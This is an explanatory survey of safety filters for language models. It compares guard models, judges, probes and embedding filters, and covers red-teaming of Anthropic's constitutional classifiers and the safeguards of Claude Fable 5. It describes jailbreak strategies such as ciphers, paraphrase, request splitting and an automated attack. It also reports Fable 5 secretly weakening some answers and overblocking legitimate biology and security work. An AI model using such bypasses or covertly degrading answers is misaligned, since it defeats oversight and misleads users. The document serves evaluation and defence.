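Microsoft's result is probably a poor measure of how well its service can detect harmful requests. The same service had an F1 of 0.82 on a collection of prompt injections, so the test may have used a function designed for injections, or a lenient setting for other harms.

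Enkrypt's own results also warrant some caution. Several of the same researchers created SAGE, and they assembled a set of long jailbreak prompts on which Enkrypt's service scored a perfect 1.000 and GPT-4o scored 0.463. A vendor that builds its own test may choose difficulties that its product already handles, though such a test can still be fair.

### Testing on collections a filter has never seen

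Developers usually combine several collections of prompts, train a filter on most of the mixture and test it on the rest. The test prompts are new to the filter but come from the same sources as the training prompts. If one source contains only attacks and another only harmless emails, a filter can score well by recognising the source.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates results. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The study used 18 collections with about 105,000 texts; six collections were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A classifier trained to identify each text's source from a model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time, so a filter could easily use the same clues.

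The remedy is to hold out whole collections. With collections D₁ to Dₖ, the procedure is:

1. Leave out one collection, Dᵢ.
2. Train the filter on all the others.
3. Test it on Dᵢ.
4. Repeat until every collection has been the test set once.

An activation probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 with whole collections held out. The chance that a malicious text would score below a harmless one thus rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUROC of probes on three other models fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

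At a fixed threshold, both kinds of error increased. The probe's false-positive rate on business emails from Enron rose from 0.8% in the ordinary test to 17.4% when training had included no Enron emails. Its recall on attempts to extract a password fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. The two tests used different samples from each collection, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

The probe's results on one unfamiliar collection also did not reliably predict its results on another. It caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench, two widely used lists. Results varied with the guarded model too. The probe on Llama caught 99% of a collection of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

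Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Removing the features that best identified the source lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, probably because some of those features also help distinguish attacks from harmless texts.

Existing guard models are harder to test in this way because their developers may not disclose all the training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, instead compared ten guard models on public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the training data may have included public test prompts.

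The comparison doesn't establish memorisation, since many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which makes them harder to detect. The new set also had proportionally fewer harmless prompts (10 of 145, compared with about 500 of 1,300 in the public set), so a filter that passed everything would score 7% on the new set and 38% on the public one.

Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but it was one of two guard models that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

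A small vendor test shows how misleading it can be to evaluate a detector on familiar prompts. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) combined three small neural networks into a detector that had an F1 of 0.92 on 50 prompts they had generated for development. They acknowledge that information from the training data may have leaked into this set. On 200 held-out prompts from JailbreakBench, the detector's AUROC was only 0.75. One of the three networks had an F1 of 0.87 on the first set and 0.667 on the second. A filter that flagged every JailbreakBench prompt would also get 0.667, because half of them are harmful.

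Even a test on a held-out dataset can overstate how well a guard works in ordinary use, if that dataset resembles the training data more than real traffic does.

### How instructions change a judge's verdicts

A judge needs no training examples, but its verdicts depend on how the operator words the task. Fomin tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 10,054 texts, some of which contained indirect injections, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material such as an email. Only the judge's instructions changed:

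| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify the text | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Explicit mention of indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Explicitly mentioning indirect injection in the judge's prompt raised recall and lowered the false-positive rate. Better wording can therefore make a judge more accurate, not just stricter or more lenient.

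The "security analyst" version is much less useful than its recall suggests. It flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection, so it seems to have treated almost any email as an attack. A fifth version asked for step-by-step reasoning and produced no usable verdicts on the attacks, because the model's output ended before the verdict.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger judges may be less sensitive to their instructions. Kumar and colleagues gave their judges a short list of banned categories, a version with detailed definitions, and a version that also required reasoning in four steps. By the same conversion from F1 as before, GPT-4o caught 89% of the SAGE prompts with the short instructions and 93% with the reasoning version, while its false-positive rate on PHTest rose from 5% to 8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed more. Its catch rate rose from 86% to 97%, and its false-positive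 rate rose from 7% to 30%.

Changing a judge's model can matter as much as changing its instructions. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested a judge from Rebuff, an open-source detector of prompt injections. The judge returns a score from 0 to 1, and Rebuff's standard threshold is 0.9. Running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judge caught 89% of attacks and flagged 49% of harmless prompts. With GPT-4o and the same instructions, it caught 64% of attacks and flagged no harmless prompts.

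GPT-4o's low recall was mostly due to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.752, it caught 87% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.1%. An operator who upgrades the model behind a judge should therefore expect to set the threshold again, even if the instructions stay the same.

### How embedding filters perform

Ahmed and colleagues report that Reflex-Guard, using logistic regression, caught 94.7% of harmful prompts and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones at its default threshold. Another of their classifiers, based on decision trees, had the highest recall, at 95.9%.

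The recall figure is fairly strong evidence because the harmful test prompts came from three collections that the classifier was not trained on. The false-positive rate is weaker evidence, since the harmless training and test prompts came from the same source. Fomin's result on the Enron emails shows how much this rate can rise on unfamiliar text.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Logistic regression's precision of 93.6% would imply that it flagged about 8% of the 2,000 harmless test prompts, more than the stated 5.4%. Ahmed and colleagues report a precision of 95.2% for the decision-tree classifier at a threshold of 0.25, but they say that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027. The classifier would then have had no false positives, and its precision would have been 100%.

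At the default threshold, the decision-tree classifier caught all 60 jailbreaks that added meaningless characters to a harmful request, but none of the 60 that placed the request in a harmless-looking structure. It caught all of the second group at a threshold of 0.03, but the inconsistent figures make it unclear how many harmless prompts it would block at that setting.

Rzepka and colleagues compared their averaging filter, which keeps a Japanese chatbot on the subject of export controls, with a linear classifier. They trained the classifier on embeddings of the same 86 permitted questions and of 86 off-topic ones. They then added one to five export-control terms to each of 336 off-topic questions to make them look relevant.

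With the largest embedding model, the averaging filter refused 98.5% of questions with one added term and 100% of those with five, while the trained classifier's refusal rate fell from 98.2% to 51.5%. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that averaging is more robust, because it measures how far a question departs from the main subject.

This conclusion depends heavily on the embedding model. With each of the other four models and five added terms, the trained classifier refused more off-topic questions than the averaging filter. In the worst case, the averaging filter refused 8.9% and the classifier refused 68.5%.

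The study also never measured how many genuine questions each filter refused, so the 100% result could partly reflect a strict threshold.

The same problem affects the test on 34 off-topic questions in English. Both filters refused all 34 with the largest model, which is multilingual, and with a model trained only on Japanese. With the other three models, the averaging filter refused between 79% and 100%. The Japanese model may have placed any English text far from the permitted examples, whatever its subject. If so, filters using that model would also refuse an English speaker's question about export controls.

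### Recall and false alarms by kind of filter

Gakh and Bahsi provide the most direct comparison of keyword filters with meaning-level ones. They collected 11,000 prompts that had made a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions and added 1,000 harmless prompts. They ran the components of three open-source products, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, on both sets.

The table combines their results with those of other studies. Only rows with the same letter are comparable:

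- A is Gakh and Bahsi's test on attempts to extract hidden instructions.
- B is Fomin's test, with recall on indirect injections.
- C is Ahmed and colleagues' test on harmful requests and jailbreaks.
- D is Hartmann and colleagues' audit, with results on SBIC.

| Test | Kind of filter | Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keyword filter | Vigil's patterns | 25% | 0% |
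| A | Keyword filter | Rebuff's phrase list | 33% | 0% |
| A | Embedding filter | Vigil's search for similar attacks | 86% | 1.0% |
| A | Injection detector | ProtectAI v2 | 99% | 5.0% |
| A | Judge | GPT-4o | 87% | 2.1% |
| B | Injection detector | Prompt Guard 2 | 37% | 0.4% |
| B | Injection detector | ProtectAI v2 | 8% | 4.2% |
| B | Injection detector | Deepset | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| B | Guard model | Llama Guard | 27% | 3.0% |
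| B | Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, basic instructions | 7% | 4.4% |
| B | Activation probe | Fomin's probe, strict threshold | 53% | 3.7% |
| C | Embedding filter | Reflex-Guard, logistic regression | 95% | 5.4% |
| D | Commercial services | Range of five services | 45–78% | 9–50% |

In test A, the two keyword filters raised no false alarms but missed at least two thirds of the attacks. Both let through prompts that used a verb not on their lists. The meaning-level filters caught far more attacks and flagged between 1% and 5% of harmless prompts. Gakh and Bahsi chose the thresholds for the embedding filter and the judge using the same prompts they then scored, so the results in those two rows are somewhat inflated.

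An embedding search also depends on the examples it stores. Rebuff's search caught 72% of simple extraction attempts with altered characters, and nearly all of them after Gakh and Bahsi added attacks with altered characters to its store. An operator would not always have such close matches for a new kind of attack.

ProtectAI v2 caught 99% of the attacks in test A and 8% in test B, mainly because the tests used different kinds of attack. In Fomin's study, the same detector caught every attempt to extract a password and 74% of jailbreaks, but it missed every plainly harmful request. Its purpose is to detect injections, not harmful requests, so missing 92% of indirect injections is a more serious failure.

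Deepset had the opposite problem, flagging 82.4% of harmless texts, which is too many for most operators to use it at that setting. It caught at least 96% of every kind of attack, including 99.8% of harmful requests.

Llama Guard, which its developers trained to recognise harmful content, caught 97% of the plainly harmful requests in Fomin's study but only 29% of the jailbreaks. This helps explain why the Llama Guard models in Young's test caught no more than 22% of harmful prompts, most of which came from jailbreak collections. A single recall figure can therefore mislead an operator who expects different kinds of attack from those tested.

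Fomin's probe had the best balance in test B. It was scored only on collections it had not trained on, a restriction that did not apply to the commercial and open detectors. But the probe caught 65% of plainly harmful requests, fewer than Llama Guard, so an operator might reasonably use both.

How a product combines its components also has a large effect on its results. LLM Guard relies on ProtectAI v2 alone, at a lower threshold than Vigil's, and caught 99.9% of the attacks in test A with a false-positive rate of 12.7%. Vigil raises an alarm if a pattern matches or if ProtectAI v2 and the embedding search both flag the prompt. It caught 83.8% and flagged no harmless prompts, because the detector could not raise an alarm without the embedding search. Rebuff raises an alarm if any component flags the prompt, and caught 98.1% with a false-positive rate of 3.4%. That result assumes two changes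 proposed by Gakh and Bahsi, who say that Rebuff would be less effective without them. One lets Rebuff's check for leaked instructions catch attacks it would otherwise miss, and the other treats a prompt as malicious when the judge fails to return a score.

Vigil looks safest for harmless users, but zero false alarms in 1,000 harmless prompts is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%.

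## Red-teaming of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has paid people to attack its constitutional classifiers for thousands of hours, whereas the comparative tests involved no live attackers. It has published results for several versions. The classifiers it tested block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers look for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most questions in a domain, because someone who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers.

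### How Anthropic trains the classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed the first version from a constitution, a list of rules in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful part covers topics such as obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless part covers school chemistry, cleaning products and common medicines. It also lists harms that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as forging an ID, because this classifier should detect only chemical weapons.

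Some harmless entries, such as "purification of natural gas", reuse words from the harmful ones. This should help keep the classifier from learning "purification" as a trigger word.

Anthropic then turns the rules into training data:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests on the topics in the constitution and answers them.
2. Another model removes any refusals, which would otherwise count as harmful answers.
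3. Automatic rewriting adds paraphrases, translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, as well as combinations of these.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests written by contractors.

The first classifiers trained this way learned from rewritten examples of both harmful and harmless texts. In Karne's experiment, this kind of training prevented most of the false alarms on indirect wording.

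The request classifier is stricter about encodings and learns to block any attempt to set up coded communication, even if the coded message is harmless. This can work even for encodings that no normaliser was written to undo. But the rule also covers teaching the model a new language, so it could block a novelist who invents one for a story.

The answer classifier estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The filter can't take back a decision to stop an answer, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, however, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore use a mixture:

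p = (1 − ω) × (current score) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

In later experiments, examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40% at a fixed limit on false positives. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting also generally helped.

### Red-teaming the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 of them actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours attacking it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of points from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's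 average.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of an unguarded model's answers, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so its resistance to red-teaming is weak evidence about how well a filter that is practical to deploy would resist it.

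Paraphrase was one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports. Participants reworded harmful questions as innocent-looking ones, or got the model to write very long answers that happened to collect points. To find out how much each safeguard contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
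| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and request classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filter. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the participants mostly exploited the grading. An attacker's rewording can therefore be innocent enough to pass but no longer get a useful answer. Participants wrote these prompts to defeat the classifiers, so the first two rates would probably have been higher if participants had attacked those models directly.

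One reported attack seemed to defeat the whole system, but this was because of a programming error. The software displayed up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much partial answers would hinder an attacker in a process of 50 steps. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. The best participant's results suggest full detail for about 30 steps and half for the other 20. The chance of completing the whole process then falls by a factor of

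(0.95 / 0.50)²⁰ ≈ 376,000

This reduction depends on the assumption that one failed step ruins the whole process. If the attacker could recognise each failure and try again, the process would take about 72 attempts on average instead of 53. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors, and describe the model as illustrative.

### The revised version and the public demonstration

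Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with more rules describing harmless content, more varied rewriting and a smaller underlying model. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The test included types of rewriting absent from the training data. The researchers checked that a rewritten question had kept its meaning by comparing its answer with the answer to the original.

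The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which was not statistically significant. For people who work with chemistry, the average hides much higher rates:

| Harmless texts | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
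| Real chatbot conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26% |

Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. This suggests that smaller ones blocked advanced chemistry partly because they did not understand it well enough.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. About 13,600 others tried but passed none.

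Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The timing is hard to interpret because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which gave later attackers more reason to persist. It paid the four winners $55,000.

The most successful strategies included encodings, role-play, prompt injection and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. The classifiers were trained on rewritten examples, but red-teamers still found ways to disguise their requests.

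### Why the filter needs both the request and the answer

Cunningham and colleagues, who published the second version in January 2026, found two general weaknesses in the first design. An attacker could spread harmful content across a long text so that no single part looked dangerous, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read alone.

In the first design, the classifier for answers did not receive the user's request. Suppose 10,000 answers read like recipes, and one of them is a set of dangerous instructions disguised as a recipe. A classifier that receives only the answers has to pass the harmful one or risk blocking thousands of real recipes. Now suppose users renamed ingredients in only 20 of these conversations. A classifier that also receives the requests can focus on those 20, and the request may reveal what the names stand for.

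An exchange classifier works this way. It also helps with requests split into scattered pieces, because the model has to put the pieces together to answer. Cunningham and colleagues observed that the reassembled text often resembled ciphers the classifier had already learned to block.

Anthropic used its existing request classifier as an exchange classifier without any special training. Participants found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt as in the old design. The added context may not account for all of this improvement, because the new design also used a larger model to judge answers. The new design cost 50% more to run.

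### Comparing four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems: a new implementation of the first design, the exchange classifier, a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the final system, in which a probe screens all traffic. They counted a vulnerability as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The intervals below are exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from their counts, and compute is relative to the first design.

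| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

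Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest measured rate of vulnerabilities, with one in 198,000 attempts. However, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the 0.019 measured for the first design. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that no more than one of their 14 vulnerabilities would be found in the final one.

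There is better evidence for exchange classification in general. Participants found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three systems that use it, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first design. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, the first design would have at least 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. This calculation treats every attempt as independent, although one skilled participant can make thousands of related attempts and find several vulnerabilities.

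The red-teaming conditions also changed. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model made little difference, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they raised the maximum reward to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and replaced four of the eight questions. They also gave participants sample questions with grading lists.

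The higher rewards and extra guidance should have made attacks more effective, which would make the later systems' results more impressive. But participants no longer had to spend limited credits on each attempt. If that made them less careful, they would find fewer vulnerabilities per attempt even if the filter had not improved.

The time taken to find a vulnerability is also an unreliable measure, because the minimum tends to fall as more vulnerabilities are found. The only one found in the final system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues note was the longest minimum time for any system. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the shortest of 13 would average 2.3 hours.

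Participants found four universal jailbreaks in the first system that got at least half the detail on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none in the final system. No single attack on the two-stage cascade got full detail on every question during the bounty programme, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

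The reduction in compute is much larger than any plausible measurement error, but the size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, which compares the final system's 0.050% with the 0.38-point rise in the 2025 study, which used a different constitution and a small sample of conversations. The drop is 32% from the 0.073% measured for the new implementation of the first design. The final system also refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade, about 500 exchanges per million compared with 360. These are flag rates, so they include correct blocks.

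### What the probe adds

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe separately on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, none of them from participants whose exchanges had gone into the training data. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the smaller of the cascade's two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, with negligible extra computation.

Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers, whose rankings of the attacks were more similar. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same exchanges they measured the result on. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because equal weights did nearly as well.

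This evidence comes from recorded attacks by people who were not trying to fool the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The bounty programme for the final system is a better test of that claim, because participants could adapt to a filter that included the probe. But it tested the whole system, so it can't show how much the probe contributed. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

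### Tests by the UK and US governments

Government testers have had more success than most bounty participants, partly because they had more help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic gave the testers unprotected versions of its models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. The scores show a tester whether a change brought an attack closer to success, even if the classifier still blocks it.

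The testers found several universal jailbreaks in different versions of the system, including some that relied on encodings or on splitting up harmful text. One of them led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of simply training it to recognise that attack.

AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, whichever company made it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also states that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in one model as in another released six months earlier. According to the UK government statement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours. AISI tested complete systems, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from filters.

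In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first fully automated attack to defeat the constitutional classifiers. On harmful biology questions not used to develop it, the attack raised the average answer score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with better prompting. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. The attack also defeated OpenAI's request filter for GPT-5, with an average score of 75.6%.

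The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, more than three times the total that participants in the bounty programme made against the final system. The queries cost only about $330, so the price would not stop many attackers. However, AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects an ordinary account would be banned for triggering so many flags. The attack also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

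AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop this attack. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, since a filter that checks each exchange separately can't detect that someone is testing it. Both companies have since added measures against the attack.

More recent government results are mostly favourable to Anthropic but less detailed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and agreed that they were extremely strong. Outside testing also depends on the company's cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

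### What a disguise costs the attacker

Several studies have measured how much disguising a model's answers worsens them. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter a request and disguise the answer, using Claude Opus 4 and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. Accuracy was 74.2% without a disguise, 32.3% with the first attack and 49% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, only slightly below the model's score under the first attack.

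An earlier paper, *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), also found large losses, with one jailbreak reducing accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 91%. The losses were not generally smaller for jailbreaks that succeeded more often, nor were they smaller for more capable models.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology and other science questions, and reached a different conclusion about how jailbreaks affect capability. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort.

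The main reason seems to be that stronger models are better at decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Claude Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not. *The Jailbreak Tax* tested older models and different attacks, so both findings may be correct for the models they cover.

An average over 28 jailbreaks can still mislead, because most of them no longer work against the classifiers. Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts and checked how many of the resulting exchanges the current classifier let through:

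| Type of jailbreak | Exchanges that passed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's automated attack | 92–100% | under 5% |
| Best prompt injection, on two of three models | 84% | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most others | close to 0% | varied widely |

The test used only 25 prompts, so each one changes the pass rate by four percentage points. Even so, the table shows a large difference between attackers. Someone who relies on a cipher has to use a complicated one and accept much worse answers. A well-equipped attacker can avoid most of that loss in quality, because the automated attack misleads the classifier without disguising the question.

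Sharma and colleagues noticed another possible drawback of disguise. Some jailbreaks damaged the model's answers so much that the damage itself seemed to make the classifier more likely to flag them. If a model could write fluently under a disguise, the classifier would lose that clue as well.

The loss also depends on the task. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, but by 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment, some of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance on a longer agentic task by an average of 40%. Disguises may therefore still hinder attackers who need help with long, complicated work. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on any meaningful loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

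## What deployed systems show about word lists and false alarms

Most people whose messages pass through a deployed filter mean no harm, so its false alarms matter as much as its resistance to attack. Operators still use word lists for some of the filtering and meaning-level filters for the rest. Claude Fable 5 is an example of how meaning-level filters can affect ordinary users. Across that model and its two successors, Anthropic tightened its filters once and loosened them three times within five months.

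### Jobs that still suit a word list

AWS and Microsoft sell trained classifiers for moderation and let customers add their own word lists. A list covers terms that matter to one customer but that a general classifier isn't designed to flag, such as a competitor's name or the code name of an unreleased product. The customer knows the exact string and wants to block it in every context.

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, calls for providers of public chatbots to keep a keyword library. A technical document from February 2024 set a minimum of 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of eight risks, such as subversion and terrorism, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These smaller minimums add up to only 2,500, so providers had a lot of freedom in choosing the rest.

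An inspector can easily count keywords, but the count doesn't measure how much harmful text a list catches. The 2024 document also required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set included questions about Chinese politics, history and ethnic groups, many of which a crude word list would block.

OpenAI has used a list for a much narrower purpose, to block particular people's names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier invented allegations against both men, and Hood had threatened to sue. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly did not have the problem, which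 suggests that the block was a filter in ChatGPT and not something the model had learned. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name again.

A name block makes sense as an emergency measure because it works immediately, while retraining a model to stop inventing claims about one person is slow and may fail. But it also blocks true statements about that person and everyone with the same name. Outsiders can also use it to interfere with conversations. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image containing a blocked name in faint text could stop ChatGPT mid-conversation.

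Word lists work best for strings that nobody can usefully reword, such as leaked passwords. They work less well for names, because a model can repeat a false claim about "the mayor" without naming him. They are unsuitable for biological weapon instructions, so Anthropic uses trained classifiers to detect those.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

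On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. It now blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because the model had become more useful in real laboratory work. In one test, models of this class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

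Blocking nearly all biology is easy for a classifier because it only has to recognise the subject. Rewording a harmful question to sound like routine research hides its aim, but the question is still about biology. The broad rule therefore gave Anthropic some protection against the kind of paraphrase that defeats many guard models, though it also blocked innocent questions about biology.

The cybersecurity classifier soon affected security workers too. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had sent his routine work on incident response and forensics to Opus 4.8. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, often had the same effect. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy,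 who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Fable 5 drew the strongest protests for deliberately weakening its answers, without telling users, when it detected certain requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping the companies most willing to break its terms. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits appalling, and the policy researcher Dean Ball called them "secret sabotage".

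Anthropic made the restriction visible within about a day and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that false positives might increase as it refined the classifiers. The reversal was important even though the affected share was tiny, because users who know about a false alarm can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, while those who receive a weakened answer without notice may rely on it.

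### The bypass and the retrained classifier

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day.

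Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed nothing dangerous, because all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By this account, the filter had missed something it was supposed to block, but attackers had gained no new ability. The shutdown also had drawbacks. Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the same tools can help both defenders and attackers.

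Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure measures recall on one method that the developers already knew when they trained the classifier. It does not measure how many harmful requests of other kinds the classifier would catch, or how well it would handle a new technique.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Days after the model's return, *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian security press, reported that the model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. Anthropic has not published how much the false-positive rate rose, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many extra false alarms the classifier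 raised for each attack it blocked.

### How the safety margin works

Many of these false alarms were intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it considers probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

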